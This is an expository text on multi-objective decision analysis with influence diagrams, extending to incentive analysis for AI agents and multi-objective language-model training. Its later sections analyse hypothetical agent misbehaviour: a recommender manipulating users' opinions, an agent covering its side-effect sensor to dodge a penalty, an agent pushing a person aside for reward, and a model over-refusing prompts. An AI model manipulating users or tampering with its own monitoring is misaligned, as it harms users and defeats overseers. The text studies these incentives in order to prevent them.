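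The driller therefore seems to prefer 2 points of damage to none, and a $2,000 loss to no loss. By scaling and adding these preferences, the program can derive that he prefers any policy to any other. Razak's program avoids this by checking the statements first. It looks for positive weights under which every stated preference holds, and if there are none, the modeler has to go back to the decision maker.

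A single mistake can also do harm without causing a contradiction. If the driller's real price is $600, his first statement has already excluded it, yet all his later answers could still fit prices above $750. Wei and colleagues note that the polyhedral method assumes error-free answers. According to *Preference Robust Ordinal Priority Approach with Preference Elicitation under Incomplete Information* (2024), answers may conflict because people violate the axioms of expected utility or because the information about their preferences has been contaminated.

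Several methods tolerate errors in the decision maker's answers. Bertsimas and O'Hair (2013) assume that a limited number of past answers may be wrong and choose questions that are still useful if so. Bayesian methods make weights that conflict with an answer less likely instead of excluding them. Zilberstein and colleagues allow each answer to be off by a fixed margin. In their simulations, the combined method and a rival needed similarly few questions when the answers were perfect, but the combined method had 30% less error when the answers were noisy.

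A margin would reconcile the driller's two statements. At $725 per point, the first is off by $100 and the second by $250. If his price is between $700 and $750, his two most profitable policies differ in score by less than $150, so he can choose either without resolving the conflict. If he misspoke in one answer, his price could lie far outside that range, and the modeler should ask him both questions again.

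## Budgets, limits and cost per unit of benefit

A driller who can't say how much money a point of damage is worth may still be able to set a limit on damage and look for the most profitable policy within it. Alternatively, an analyst can leave the exchange rate between money and damage open and report the best policy for every possible rate. Health economists usually compare treatments this way. Neither method requires choosing a rate in advance, but both eventually come back to it.

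### Three kinds of limit

If the driller caps expected damage at 13 points, his best policy is to take soundings and drill only if the result is closed. If he instead put a price on each point of damage, no price would lead him to choose this policy. Its expected damage is 12.78 points, but the actual damage exceeds 13 points in 24% of cases, because taking soundings and then drilling always causes at least 18 points. A cap on expected damage therefore suits a company with many sites better than the owner of one.

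The driller could instead cap the probability of a bad outcome, which is called a chance constraint. He could also cap the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which is the average of the worst outcomes, such as the average damage in the worst fifth of cases. For the policy of drilling only on a closed result, the worst fifth consists of all the dry holes (probability 0.05, 28 points), all the wet ones (0.09, 22 points) and just enough of the soaking ones (0.06 of their 0.10, 18 points) to reach 0.20. Their average damage is (0.05 × 28 + 0.09 × 22 + 0.06 × 18) / 0.20 = 22.3 points.

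| Policy | Expected payoff | Expected damage | Chance of more than 25 points | Average damage in the worst fifth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test, drill if closed or open | 22.5 | 17.56 | 0.20 | 28 |
| Drill without testing | 20 | 14.20 | 0 | 18 |
| Test, drill only if closed | 11 | 12.78 | 0.05 | 22.3 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The three kinds of limit can lead to three different policies. If the driller caps expected damage at 13, he should choose the third row. If he instead accepts at most a 0.25 chance of more than 25 points, he should choose the first row, and if he wants the worst fifth of outcomes to average no more than 20 points, the second.

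A chance constraint limits the probability of a bad outcome but not its severity. If a dry hole after the soundings caused 280 points of damage instead of 28, the first policy would still meet the 0.25 limit, but its average damage in the worst fifth of outcomes would rise to 280. Salo and colleagues also describe expected downside risk, which averages the shortfall below a target and counts every result above the target as zero. With breaking even as the target, drilling without testing has a downside risk of $35,000, compared with $11,600 for drilling only on a closed result.

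### Why a limit prevents step-by-step solution

Suppose the driller has a limit of 15 points of expected damage and has decided to take the soundings, which use 10. Weighted by the probability of each result, drilling adds 2.78 points after a closed result and 4.78 after an open one. The remaining 5 points allow him to drill after either result but not both, so whether he may drill after an open result depends on what he would have done after a closed one. Keeping a single best value per branch therefore fails, as it did for the crew without a radio.

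Applying the limit separately to each branch doesn't work either. With the original limit of 13, the driller couldn't drill after a closed result, because the expected damage in that branch would be 10 + 11.6 = 21.6 points. Drilling after any other result has a higher expected damage, and drilling without a test has an expected damage of 14.2 points. The driller would therefore leave the site alone and miss a policy that earns $11,000 and is within the limit overall.

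A modeler can enforce a cap on an expected value by first computing the undominated policies and then removing those over the limit. This method fails for limits on the worst outcomes, because the undominated set contains only expected values. *Risk-averse decision strategies for influence diagrams using rooted junction trees* (Herrala, Terho and Oliveira, 2024) explains that the expected utilities of separate value nodes add up to the total expected utility, but the worst outcomes depend on how the results at different nodes combine.

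### Turning the diagram into a linear program

Salo and colleagues developed Decision Programming, which handles the whole diagram at once. A path is one complete combination of choices and events, such as "test, dry, closed, drill". The driller has 24 possible paths. For each path *s*, p(*s*) is the product of the probabilities of its chance events. For the example path, it is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05.

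The unknowns are of two kinds. A binary variable z equals 1 if the policy makes a particular choice in a particular state of information, and 0 otherwise. The driller needs ten of these, two for the choice about testing and eight for drilling or not drilling after a closed, open, diffuse or missing result. Each path also has a variable π(*s*), its actual probability under the chosen policy. The program maximises Σ π(*s*) × U(*s*), where U(*s*) is the utility of the path, subject to these constraints:

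- For each decision and each state of information, the z variables sum to 1, so the policy makes exactly one choice.
- 0 ≤ π(*s*) ≤ p(*s*).
- π(*s*) ≤ z for every choice on the path.
- π(*s*) ≥ p(*s*) + (the sum of the z variables on the path) − (the number of decisions).

If the policy includes testing and drilling after a closed result, both z variables on the example path are 1. The last constraint then gives π ≥ 0.05 + 2 − 2, so π is exactly 0.05. If the policy makes either choice differently, one z is 0 and π must be 0 too. Every constraint is linear, even though the probability of a path is a product of chance probabilities and z variables.

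The last constraint keeps loss-making paths in the calculation. The driller loses $80,000 on the example path, so without that constraint the program could raise the expected payoff by setting π to 0. Salo and colleagues point out that the modeler can omit the constraint after rescaling the utilities so that none is negative. But if there is a cap on damage, the program could then lower the calculated damage by dropping the paths with the most damage. Terho and colleagues therefore require the program to count every path that agrees with the policy when there is such a cap.

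Limits are now easy to add. The cap on expected damage is

Σ π(*s*) × damage(*s*) ≤ 13

and the chance constraint is

Σ π(*s*) over all paths with more than 25 points of damage ≤ 0.25

A strict budget is a chance constraint that requires the probability of overspending to be 0. The same kind of constraint can rule out illogical combinations, such as using equipment that nobody has bought. A limit on the worst fifth requires more variables. Each path gets one for the part of its probability that belongs to the worst fifth, and these parts must sum to 0.20. Binary variables ensure that the worst paths are counted first, as in the calculation of 22.3 above.

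### Listing every undominated policy

Salo and colleagues also use the linear program to find all the undominated policies when a diagram has several value nodes. The modeler chooses any positive weights to start with, and the program repeats three steps:

1. It finds the policy with the highest weighted sum of expected results.
2. It adds a constraint that excludes this exact policy, by requiring at least one z variable to change.
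3. It adds constraints that require any further policy to do better than this one on at least one objective.

Because of ties, the program also has to check each new policy for dominance before adding it to the list. The search ends when no policy meets the constraints.

At a price of $1,000 per point, the driller's search first finds drilling without a test, then testing and drilling if the result is closed or open, then doing nothing. The fourth policy, drilling only if the result is closed, has a negative score at that price, but the program still finds it because it causes less damage than the first two and earns more than the third.

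The objectives can also be two measures of the same quantity. In the pig farm problem, a standard test case, a vet tests each pig for a disease once a month for three months. After each test, the vet can give the pig an injection, which costs 100 Danish kroner. In the fourth month, the farmer sells healthy pigs for 1,000 kroner and ill ones for 300. The vet has no records for individual pigs, so each month's choice can depend only on the latest test. Salo and colleagues find that four of the 64 policies are undominated on average income and average income in the worst fifth of cases.

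The policy with the highest average income, 727 kroner, is to inject only after a positive test in the second or third month. The policy that does best in the worst fifth is never to inject, which yields about 669 kroner on average. This is because a pig that stays ill despite an injection brings in only 200 kroner after the vet's fee, while an ill pig without injections brings in 300. None of the four policies includes an injection in the first month or after a negative test, so the farmer can rule those out without deciding how cautious to be.

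### Computing times and later versions

The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of nodes, so the original method quickly becomes slow. Salo and colleagues tested it on a structure with several sensors, each informing one decision about reinforcement, with no communication between them. With eight sensors, the program took an average of 8,474 seconds. This fell to 269 seconds when they added a constraint that the path probabilities sum to 1 whenever a partial solution violated it. With nine sensors, the program took about 29 minutes on average with this constraint, but without it found no solution within seven hours.

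The method's advantage over checking every policy is greatest when there are many more policies than paths. With four sensors that don't share their readings, there are 256 policies and 1,024 paths. If every decision can use all four readings, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ policies but the same number of paths, and the program can still find the best policy quickly. An engineer can therefore compare the two designs to see whether a communication link is worth its cost.

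Later work has mainly tried to reduce the number of variables or give the solver a better start. In *Solving influence diagrams via efficient mixed-integer programming formulations and heuristics*, Hankimaa, Herrala and colleagues (2023) tightened the constraints and added a quick search that finds a good first policy. Terho and colleagues group the paths that no decision maker can tell apart. The driller can't see the oil before drilling, so under any policy, "test, dry, closed, drill" and "test, soaking, closed, drill" are either both possible or both impossible. Using one variable for each such group reduces his 24 path variables to eight.

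*Integer programming on the junction tree polytope for influence diagrams* (2019) introduced a different approach that avoids complete paths. It groups the nodes into small overlapping clusters that form a tree, called a rooted junction tree, and uses variables for the probabilities within each cluster. Constraints ensure that neighbouring clusters have matching probabilities for the nodes they share. The size of the program then depends mainly on the largest cluster rather than the total number of nodes, so the approach works well for problems that repeat a pattern each period.

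The junction tree formulation originally handled only expected utility. Herrala and colleagues extended it to chance constraints and CVaR by merging all the value nodes into one, so that a single cluster contains the full distribution of results. This makes the clusters larger. In the pig farm problem, the program could otherwise drop each month's fee after counting it, but now it has to keep track of every earlier injection until the sale.

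Terho and colleagues compared the three methods on 50 random problems of each size, with a limit of one hour and 16 GB of memory. The last column of the table gives results for the improved version of the path method by Hankimaa and colleagues. Times are averages over the problems each method solved.

| Problem | Grouped paths | Rooted junction tree | All paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driller with six available tests | 10 s | 804 s | 1,878 s |
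| Driller with seven available tests | 107 s | None solved | None solved |
| Turbine maintenance, 3 states per chance node | 2.6 s | 42 s | None solved |
| Turbine maintenance, 6 states per chance node | 1,111 s | None solved | None solved |
| Lake restoration with CVaR, 5 states per node | 0.1 s | 8 s | 3,079 s (1 of 50 solved) |
| Lake restoration with CVaR, 9 states per node | 1.1 s | 3,080 s (37 of 50 solved) | None solved |

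Grouping paths helps most when many uncertain quantities stay hidden from the decision maker, but the computation ran out of memory on the driller's problem with eight tests. The driller had to choose all the tests at the start. If the driller can instead see one result before ordering the next test, the rooted junction tree is faster. Terho and colleagues conclude that no method is best for every type of problem and that modelers need better guidance on which to use.

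### Cost per healthy year

Health services often have to decide whether a treatment's benefit justifies its cost without an agreed price for health. Arias and Díez (2014), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis with influence diagrams*, keep the two apart. Some value nodes contain costs and others contain health effects, usually in quality-adjusted life-years, or QALYs, which count a year in poor health as less than a full year. For a willingness to pay of λ per year, each policy has a net monetary benefit of

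λ × effect − cost

and the analysis reports which policy has the highest net benefit for every λ above zero.

Suppose that a patient can have no treatment, treatment A or treatment B.

| Option | Cost | Healthy years | Extra cost per extra year, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 10 | |
| A | 20,000 | 10.5 | 20,000 / 0.5 = 40,000 |
| B | 50,000 | 10.8 | 30,000 / 0.3 = 100,000 |

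No treatment is best if a healthy year is worth less than 40,000, A is best between 40,000 and 100,000, and B is best above that. At 70,000 per year, A has a net benefit of 715,000, compared with 706,000 for B. The extra 0.3 years that B provides over A cost 100,000 per year, more than someone willing to pay 70,000 would accept. Comparing B directly with no treatment would be misleading, because B then costs 50,000 for 0.8 years, or 62,500 per year, which is below 70,000.

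Another treatment, C, costs 40,000 and gives 10.6 healthy years, so it is more effective than A and cheaper than B. Under a cap of 40,000 per patient, C is the best single treatment, but it isn't best at any λ. The driller's policy of drilling only on a closed result is similar. A health service with many similar patients could do better by giving A to a third of them and B to the rest, which costs the same and gives 10.7 years on average. It would then have to explain why patients with the same illness get different treatments.

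### Carrying the intervals through a sequence of decisions

When there is only one decision, the analyst can calculate the thresholds in a table like the one above. When a test comes before the treatment, the value of the test and the best treatment after each result both depend on λ. Arias and Díez give an example of a disease that affects 14% of patients. Therapy 1 costs €20,000. Therapy 2 costs €70,000 and helps patients with the disease more. Both slightly harm patients without it. A test costs €150, detects 90% of cases and is negative for 93% of patients without the disease.

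Their program works backwards like ordinary variable elimination, but it stores a list of intervals for λ, each with a cost, an effect and a policy, instead of one number.

1. After a positive result, no therapy is best below €10,739 per QALY, therapy 1 is best up to €33,384, and therapy 2 is best above that. After a negative result, no therapy is always best.
2. To remove the test result, the program collects the thresholds from both results and averages the costs and effects within each interval. For example, testing and then giving therapy 1 after a positive result costs an average of €3,874 and yields 9.11 QALYs.
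3. To remove the decision about testing, it compares testing with not testing within each interval. This can create new thresholds, and the program deletes any that no longer separate different policies.

The final answer has three intervals. Below €11,171 per QALY, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Between €11,171 and €33,384, the doctor should test and give therapy 1 after a positive result. Above €33,384, the doctor should still test, but give therapy 2 after a positive result.

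If the program kept only one therapy after a positive result, it could give the wrong advice about the test. Suppose it kept therapy 2, the most effective one. Testing would then cost about €21,072 per QALY gained, and a health service willing to pay €15,000 would reject the test, even though testing and giving therapy 1 is worthwhile at that threshold. The test's cost also shifts the thresholds, so at €11,000 per QALY a doctor should treat a patient who has already tested positive, but should not have ordered the test.

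An analyst could instead combine cost and effect into one number and solve the diagram at many values of λ. Arias and Díez object that an exact answer would take infinitely many runs, which is true for a fixed grid of values because it can miss a narrow interval. However, the repeated search used for the driller finds the exact thresholds in a few runs. The interval method's advantage is that it needs only one run.

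Arias and Díez tested their method on two medical diagrams. Mediastinet, which has 27 variables, helps doctors find out how far a lung cancer has spread, and Arthronet, which has 23, deals with knee replacement. Equivalent decision trees would have billions of branches. Finding the best policy for Mediastinet at a single price of €30,000 per QALY, the reference value in Spain, took 18 milliseconds, and finding it for every price took 57. For Arthronet, the times were 38 and 266 milliseconds. The number of intervals could grow exponentially in the worst case, but it evidently stayed small here. At these speeds, an analyst could repeat either analysis 10,000 times with different probabilities in less than an hour.

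*Markov Influence Diagrams* later applied the method to diseases that develop over many periods, and *Cost-effectiveness analysis with decision analysis networks* (2021) applied it to problems in which the order of the decisions can vary.

### The case against hard limits

Under a limit, damage just below the limit counts for nothing and damage just above it is forbidden, though hardly anyone thinks about damage this way. With the cap at 13 points, the driller accepts 12.78 points to earn $11,000 but refuses 1.42 more points that would earn him another $9,000. No single price per point is consistent with both choices.

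The cap also makes his decision sensitive to small errors. At 12.7 points instead of 13, his best policy would be to leave the site alone, and he would lose $11,000 over a difference that no geologist could measure. Choosing the cap sets his exchange rate, even if nobody states or discusses it.

The objection is strongest when the driller chose the number himself and could change it. If he wants to avoid the worst outcomes, he can instead decide, as Salo and colleagues suggest, how much of his overall average payoff he would give up to raise the average of the worst cases by one unit. If he would give up between 22 and 40 cents of expected payoff to raise his average payoff in the worst fifth of cases by a dollar, his best policy is again to test and drill only on a closed result. He can therefore justify that policy without any limit. This assumes that his answer doesn't depend on his expected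 payoff.

Some limits, however, do not come from the decision maker's preferences. If the driller loses his licence for exceeding the 13 points his permit allows, the consequences change abruptly at 13, and the model should show this. A permit would probably limit the actual damage, though, so the modeler should use a chance constraint instead of a cap on the average. If the only penalty is a fine, the modeler should enter it as a cost, because the driller may reasonably prefer to pay it.

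Safety rules have a different justification. The villagers bear the damage, and they may not have agreed to accept more of it whenever the driller's profits are high enough. A limit is also easier to enforce, because an inspector needs to estimate only the damage. To apply a price, the inspector also has to check the driller's profit forecasts. Because the driller has every reason to inflate those forecasts, a slightly wrong limit may be better than a price.

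A fixed budget implies a price for an extra unit of benefit, even if no more money is available. Suppose a hospital has a budget of 3.5 million and 100 patients who could each have treatment A or B from the first example. It can give everyone A for 2 million and use the rest to switch 50 of them to B. Switching one more patient would cost another 30,000 and gain 0.3 healthy years, so at this budget another healthy year costs 100,000. With a budget of 1 million, the hospital could give A to only 50 patients, and another healthy year would cost 40,000. If another department could gain a healthy year for 20,000, the managers should consider moving money there.

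The modeler can make the tradeoff visible by solving the diagram at several limits and showing the results to whoever sets them.

| Limit on expected damage | Best policy | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Below 12.78 | Do nothing | 0 |
| 12.78 to just under 14.20 | Test, drill only if closed | 11 |
| 14.20 to just under 17.56 | Drill without testing | 20 |
| 17.56 or more | Test, drill if closed or open | 22.5 |

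A regulator who sees this table may keep the limit at 13, but will know that raising it to 14.2 would be worth $9,000 to the driller.

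## Decision models for AI systems with several objectives

The designer of an AI system is in a position like the regulator's, in that the designer chooses the objectives and a training process then searches for a policy that scores well on them, which may not be the policy the designer intended. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use influence diagrams to spot such mismatches in advance. Analysts traditionally draw these diagrams to help someone decide well, but here the purpose is to predict what an agent, meaning a system that makes decisions, will do if training makes it optimal for a given objective.

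The causal influence diagram has the usual decision, chance and value nodes, and adds two rules. Every arc has to reflect cause and effect, so the diagram also shows what would happen if someone intervened. Value nodes, here called utility nodes, can't have children. This rules out nodes that combine other utility nodes, and the agent maximises the expected sum of all its utility nodes. A designer who thinks two objectives interact therefore has to put both in the same utility node.

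### Testing for an incentive to control something

One example is a system that recommends posts and earns a point for each click. The posts affect clicks directly and also by changing the user's opinions. The designers want clicks, but they don't want the system to push users towards opinions that make them more predictable.

Everitt and colleagues define an instrumental control incentive by supposing that an agent makes its best choice, but one variable X behaves as if the agent had chosen something else. If that would change the agent's expected utility, the agent has an incentive to control X. They prove that a diagram with a single decision allows such an incentive if and only if a directed path runs from the decision through X to a utility node.

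The user's opinions after reading the posts lie on such a path, so the system may have an incentive to change them. The user's original opinions affect clicks, and the system could benefit from setting them if it had the power, but they are not on such a path because no arc leads to them from the choice of posts.

The designers can remove the system's incentive to change the user's opinions by rewarding predicted clicks instead of actual ones. The predictions come from a separate model of the user's original preferences. No path then leads from the changed opinions to the reward, but the system still has a reason to offer posts that the user would like. This works only if the model leaves out the effect of earlier posts on the user's opinions.

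Later work builds on the same test. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects it to intention and proves that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if a directed path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses causal influence diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows.

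### A penalty for side effects

A designer can apply the test using only the graph, before knowing any numbers. But Everitt and colleagues point out that it can't compare the strength of different incentives. This limitation matters for an agent with two objectives.

Suppose the agent can choose plan A, which scores 10 on its task and has a side effect of 8, or plan B, which scores 7 and has a side effect of 1. The designer adds a second utility node that subtracts 0.8 for each unit of side effect that a sensor reports.

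| Plan | Task score | Sensor reading | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| B | 7 | 1 | 0.8 | **6.2** |
| A, if the sensor misreads it | 10 | 4 | 3.2 | **6.8** |

With a correct sensor, the agent picks plan B. A path runs from the plan through the side effect to the penalty, so the diagram allows an incentive to control the side effect. The agent has this incentive under the definition, because its total would fall from 6.2 to 0.6 if it followed plan B but the side effect were as large as under plan A.

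Suppose the designer sets the penalty at 0.4 per unit. Plan A scores 6.8 and plan B scores 6.6, so the agent picks A. It still has an incentive to reduce the side effect, since plan A with B's side effect would score 9.6. But switching to B would lose more task reward than it would save in penalties. The agent switches to B when the penalty rises above 3/7, or about 0.43 per unit, though the graph stays the same. A penalty of zero would remove the incentive but leave the path in the graph.

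In the last row of the table, the sensor reports only half of plan A's side effect, and the agent picks A even though A is really worth 3.6 and B is worth 6.2. It picks A whenever the reading is below 4.75. The sensor reading is a proxy attribute, and here the quality of the agent's choice depends on how accurate that proxy is.

Raising the penalty above 1 per unit would make the agent choose B again despite the faulty reading. It would also make the agent too cautious about side effects that the sensor reads correctly. For instance, a plan that scores 9.5 with a side effect of 4 is slightly better than B at the intended penalty of 0.8, but the agent would reject it at 1.1.

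A higher penalty doesn't help if the agent can interfere with the sensor. Suppose it can cover the sensor before carrying out plan A, at a loss of half a point of task score. The sensor then reads zero and the total is 9.5, whereas B can never score more than 7. The designer could have anticipated this from the graph, because a path runs from the agent's choice through the state of the sensor to the penalty.

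### Disregarding an influence instead of penalising it

A penalty requires someone to say how bad each outcome is. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose an alternative for what they call delicate variables, which are hard to score and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs. Their method trains the agent only on the effects its actions have on the reward through paths that avoid the delicate variable.

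The calculation has three steps:

1. The designer chooses a default action or policy, such as a random one.
2. A simulation works out how the delicate variable would develop under that default.
3. The program scores each of the agent's actions with the delicate variable fixed at those default values.

The agent then gains nothing in training by changing the delicate variable. If a full simulation isn't possible, the designer can use a rule for how the variable normally changes, or hold it at its current value.

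Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way gives a reward of 1. The short way gives 10, but a person is standing in it. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and collects 10. A penalty of 11 for pushing would reduce this to −1, so the agent would go the long way. The path-specific objective needs no penalty. It scores every action as if the person were still standing on the path, so the short way gives no reward and the agent goes the long way. But if the person falls into the river by accident, the agent takes the short way, because it is now open anyway. In this respect the method differs from rules that require an agent to keep part of the world unchanged.

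The two plans show when disregarding an influence is safer than penalising it. Suppose that 4 of plan A's 10 points come from exploiting the side effect. With the side effect fixed at its default of zero, A scores only 6, so the agent picks B even without a penalty or sensor. But if the side effect is just a by-product of the work, A still scores 10 and B 7. The agent then picks A and causes all 8 units of harm, because the objective gives it no reason to avoid them.

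A designer can combine the two approaches. If they keep the penalty of 0.8 and treat the sensor's state as delicate, the program scores every plan as if nobody had covered the sensor. Covering it and following plan A then scores 9.5 − 6.4 = 3.1, so the agent picks B. This removes the incentive to tamper with the sensor, but it can't correct a sensor that is inaccurate for other reasons.

Farquhar and colleagues call a variable stable if an agent with no incentive to influence it is unlikely to harm it, and their method is safe only for stable variables. They demonstrated this limitation in a simulated recommender with 10 types of user and 10 types of article, in which users become more interested in whatever they see. Path-specific training slowed the change in users' preferences without meaningfully reducing accuracy, and it added less than 15% to the training time. The preferences still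 changed, and even random recommendations changed them somewhat. Accurate recommendations show users the same topics repeatedly, so an accurate recommender shifts their tastes even with no incentive to do so.

The effects that the method needs are also hard to measure. Experiments on the real system over more than one step can't separate the influence that passes through the delicate variable from the rest without further assumptions. The designer therefore depends on a simulation, and an error in the simulation could distort the objective just as a faulty sensor distorts a penalty.

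### Whether one reward number is enough

Causal influence diagrams add an agent's objectives into one total, as does most reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to maximise the sum of the numerical rewards it receives at each step. In 2021 researchers argued over whether a single number per step is enough.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, hypothesise that maximising one reward in a rich environment can produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. Their best evidence comes from the board game Go. Earlier programmers had treated openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems with their own objectives. AlphaZero received only +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and learned by itself to balance attack against defence and influence against territory. In Keeney's terms, these goals were means to winning, and an agent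 can learn the value of each from how much it helps to win. Silver and colleagues add that one reward can also represent a weighted combination of objectives, and that a method for the general problem will cover the special cases.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that a single reward is the special case, since a method that handles any number of rewards can also handle one. They accept that one reward may be enough for an agent to acquire knowledge or to imitate, but they argue that people who build AI systems often have several objectives, and that adding these together before training loses information.

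The loss is clearest when priorities change. Suppose an agent runs the driller's business with damage priced at $1,000 per point, and a new law raises the price to $2,000. If the agent has seen only a combined score, it can't tell how much of the score came from damage, so it has to learn again. If it has instead learned the payoff and damage of each undominated policy, it can recalculate the scores and immediately decide to leave the site alone. It can also explain its choice by showing how much each alternative would have earned and how much damage it would have caused.

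Vamplew and colleagues also argue for separate objectives on safety grounds. To illustrate how intelligence could emerge, Silver and colleagues had imagined an agent that earns a point for every round pebble it collects, and that eventually invents technologies and founds a company to collect more. Vamplew and colleagues compare this agent to the thought experiment of a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips. They prefer agents that weigh safety as a separate objective, and overseers who review the tradeoffs and adjust them. They concede that a superhuman system might deceive its overseers or be too complex for them to understand. The agent that covers its sensor also shows that separate objectives don't guarantee safety.

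### What a single reward can express

A mathematical result has since clarified part of the dispute. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider a reward that depends only on the current state and action, which is called a Markovian reward. They ask when such a reward can rank all policies in the same order as a rule about several objectives. They prove that it can do so only if the rule is equivalent to a weighted sum of the objectives' expected totals:

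R(*s*, *a*) = w₁R₁(*s*, *a*) + … + w_kR_k(*s*, *a*)

where *s* is the state, *a* the action and R₁ to R_k are the separate rewards. Apart from trivial cases, this excludes four familiar kinds of rule. The last column of the table applies each rule to the driller's four undominated policies. For the second rule, it rates payoff and damage from 0 to 1 over their full ranges.

| Rule | Example | Driller's best policy |
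|---|---|---|
| Strict priority | Least damage first, then payoff | Do nothing |
| Highest minimum | Maximise the lower of the two ratings | Test, drill if closed or open |
| Number of targets met | Payoff of at least 10, damage of at most 13 | Test, drill only if closed |
| Limit | Highest payoff with damage of at most 13 | Test, drill only if closed |

Any one of these policies can still result from a single reward. For the last one, the designer could give the driller's agent a point for testing, a point for drilling after a closed result and a point for walking away after any other result. Skalse and Abate confirm that a suitable reward exists for every policy that always does the same thing in the same state. But the designer has to know the best policy already to write that reward. Skalse and Abate also argue that the full ranking of policies matters because training rarely finds the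 best one, so the reward has to compare imperfect policies correctly.

The defender has a better reply if the agent has memory. Silver and colleagues claim that rewards can represent caution about risk, whereas Skalse and Abate prove that a Markovian reward can't apply a utility curve to the agent's total. Both can be right, because the answer depends on what the state includes. If it includes the running total, the agent can receive the utility of the final total as one reward at the end. A designer could reward the cautious wildcatter's agent this way. Skalse and Abate rule this out by requiring the reward function to use the original states.

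Adding memory doesn't let a single reward express rules about averages, such as a cap on expected damage. If the driller may choose at random, his best policy under a cap of 13 points is to drill without testing with probability 0.915 and otherwise do nothing, which earns $18,300 on average. Under any single reward, this mixture's value lies between those of drilling and doing nothing, so it can never be better than both. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) makes this point about foraging animals that limit their risk. The paper also accepts much of Silver's position. It grants that having several drives is not a problem in itself, because a fixed formula can merge them, and weights that change with the situation can become part of the state.

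Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, study strict priorities among objectives. Expected utility theory normally assumes continuity, which implies that a large enough gain in one objective can make up for a tiny risk to another. Someone who would refuse any profit that even slightly raised the chance of a death violates this assumption. Shakerinava and colleagues identify a condition under which such preferences need a reward with two ranked components. They find that the best policies then keep many convenient properties of the single-reward case that they would lose under hard limits.

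These results are consistent with the hypothesis about intelligence, which requires only that some reward leads to each ability. But they count against the further claim that a single reward can express whatever its designers want. How much this matters depends on whether the designers can state their wishes as exchange rates between objectives.

### Training language models on several objectives

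Developers of language models face these tradeoffs. For example, a model should be helpful without being harmful, but a refusal is usually harmless and rarely helpful. The methods below come from multi-objective learning. They adjust a model to raise its scores, without using an influence diagram or any other graph of how its answers affect the world.

*Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) compares several ways of training a model on helpfulness and harmlessness. A version trained only on harmlessness refused most prompts and had the highest harmlessness score and the lowest helpfulness score. The proposed method, which starts with equal weights on the two objectives, did well on both.

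*Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) presents a faster algorithm and tests it on models with 125 million to 7 billion parameters. The algorithm is guaranteed to converge to a point where no objective can improve without another getting worse. This rules out wasteful compromises but doesn't determine which of the remaining ones the developer gets. Even the model that refused most prompts was undominated, because no other version in its comparison was as harmless, and doing nothing is also undominated for the driller.

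A weighted sum makes the trade-off between objectives explicit. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) trains an agent that searches for documents and then answers a question. Its reward is the quality of the answer plus 0.25 times its progress in finding the right documents, with both on a scale from 0 to 1. Search progress can therefore outweigh a difference in answer quality of less than 0.25. For example, an answer rated 0.6 with no search progress scores 0.6, while an answer rated 0.5 with full progress scores 0.75.

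Before training with the combined reward, the researchers applied several weights to 3,840 saved attempts, in groups of five at the same question, and counted how many of 2,617 pairs changed order. A modeler would run the same kind of sensitivity analysis on the driller's exchange rate. When all five answers are equally bad, the answer scores give the agent nothing to learn from, but the bonus still favours the attempts that searched well.

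*EvoIdeator* (2026) uses priorities to train a model that writes research ideas. Its checklist has nine pass-or-fail requirements, five of them primary. If an idea meets at least four primary requirements, its reward is the number of primary requirements met. Otherwise, its reward is the number met out of all nine. This is meant to keep training focused on the primary requirements once nearly all of them are met.

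As printed, the formula can favour secondary requirements over primary ones. An idea that meets all five primary requirements gets 5 points, whereas one that meets three primary and all four secondary requirements gets 7. Maximising this reward would therefore favour the second idea, even though it misses two primary requirements. Giving 5 points for each primary requirement and 1 for each secondary one would restore the priority for any single idea, since the four secondary ones together are worth only 4. But training raises the average score, and a change that loses 0.1 primary requirements per idea and gains 0.7 secondary ones would raise that average by 0.2. A weighted sum therefore can't enforce a strict priority between averages.

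All these methods fix the compromise during training. *LEMUR* (2026) describes an alternative from earlier work, in which a single network takes the weights as input and learns to act well for many different weights. A user can then change the weights without retraining. A perfect network of this kind would cover the same policies as a convex coverage set, so it would still miss policies like drilling only on a closed result. That earlier work mostly assumes the separate rewards are known. *LEMUR* instead learns one reward model from each stream of human feedback and trains a set of policies using those models. Its experiments involve continuous control, such as a robot's movements, so they don't show how well the approach would work for a language model.

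### Language models as builders of decision models

Language models can also help build a decision model for someone else. Building an influence diagram requires specifying a graph, probabilities and values, and researchers have tried to automate parts of each.

*DecisionFlow* (2025) has a language model turn a written description of a situation into a structured list of actions, attributes and constraints. The model then infers a utility for each action and picks the best action that satisfies the constraints. This structure has no arcs, so it is more like the scoring table that Fenton and Neil place outside the diagram than an influence diagram.

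*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) gives an algorithm that adds value nodes to a causal graph without using a language model. A variable gets a value node only if it still contributes value once its direct effects are known. Arcs run to that node from the variable and from those effects. Emissions that matter to the driller only because they cause illness would therefore get no value node, which would avoid counting the same harm twice. Someone still has to supply the causal graph and say which variables matter in themselves.

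In *Human AI Construction of Bayesian Networks for Operational Decision Support* (2026), people and AI build a Bayesian network together. The network could supply only the chance nodes of an influence diagram. Its tables give probabilities such as 0.6903, but four decimal places don't show that a figure is accurate.

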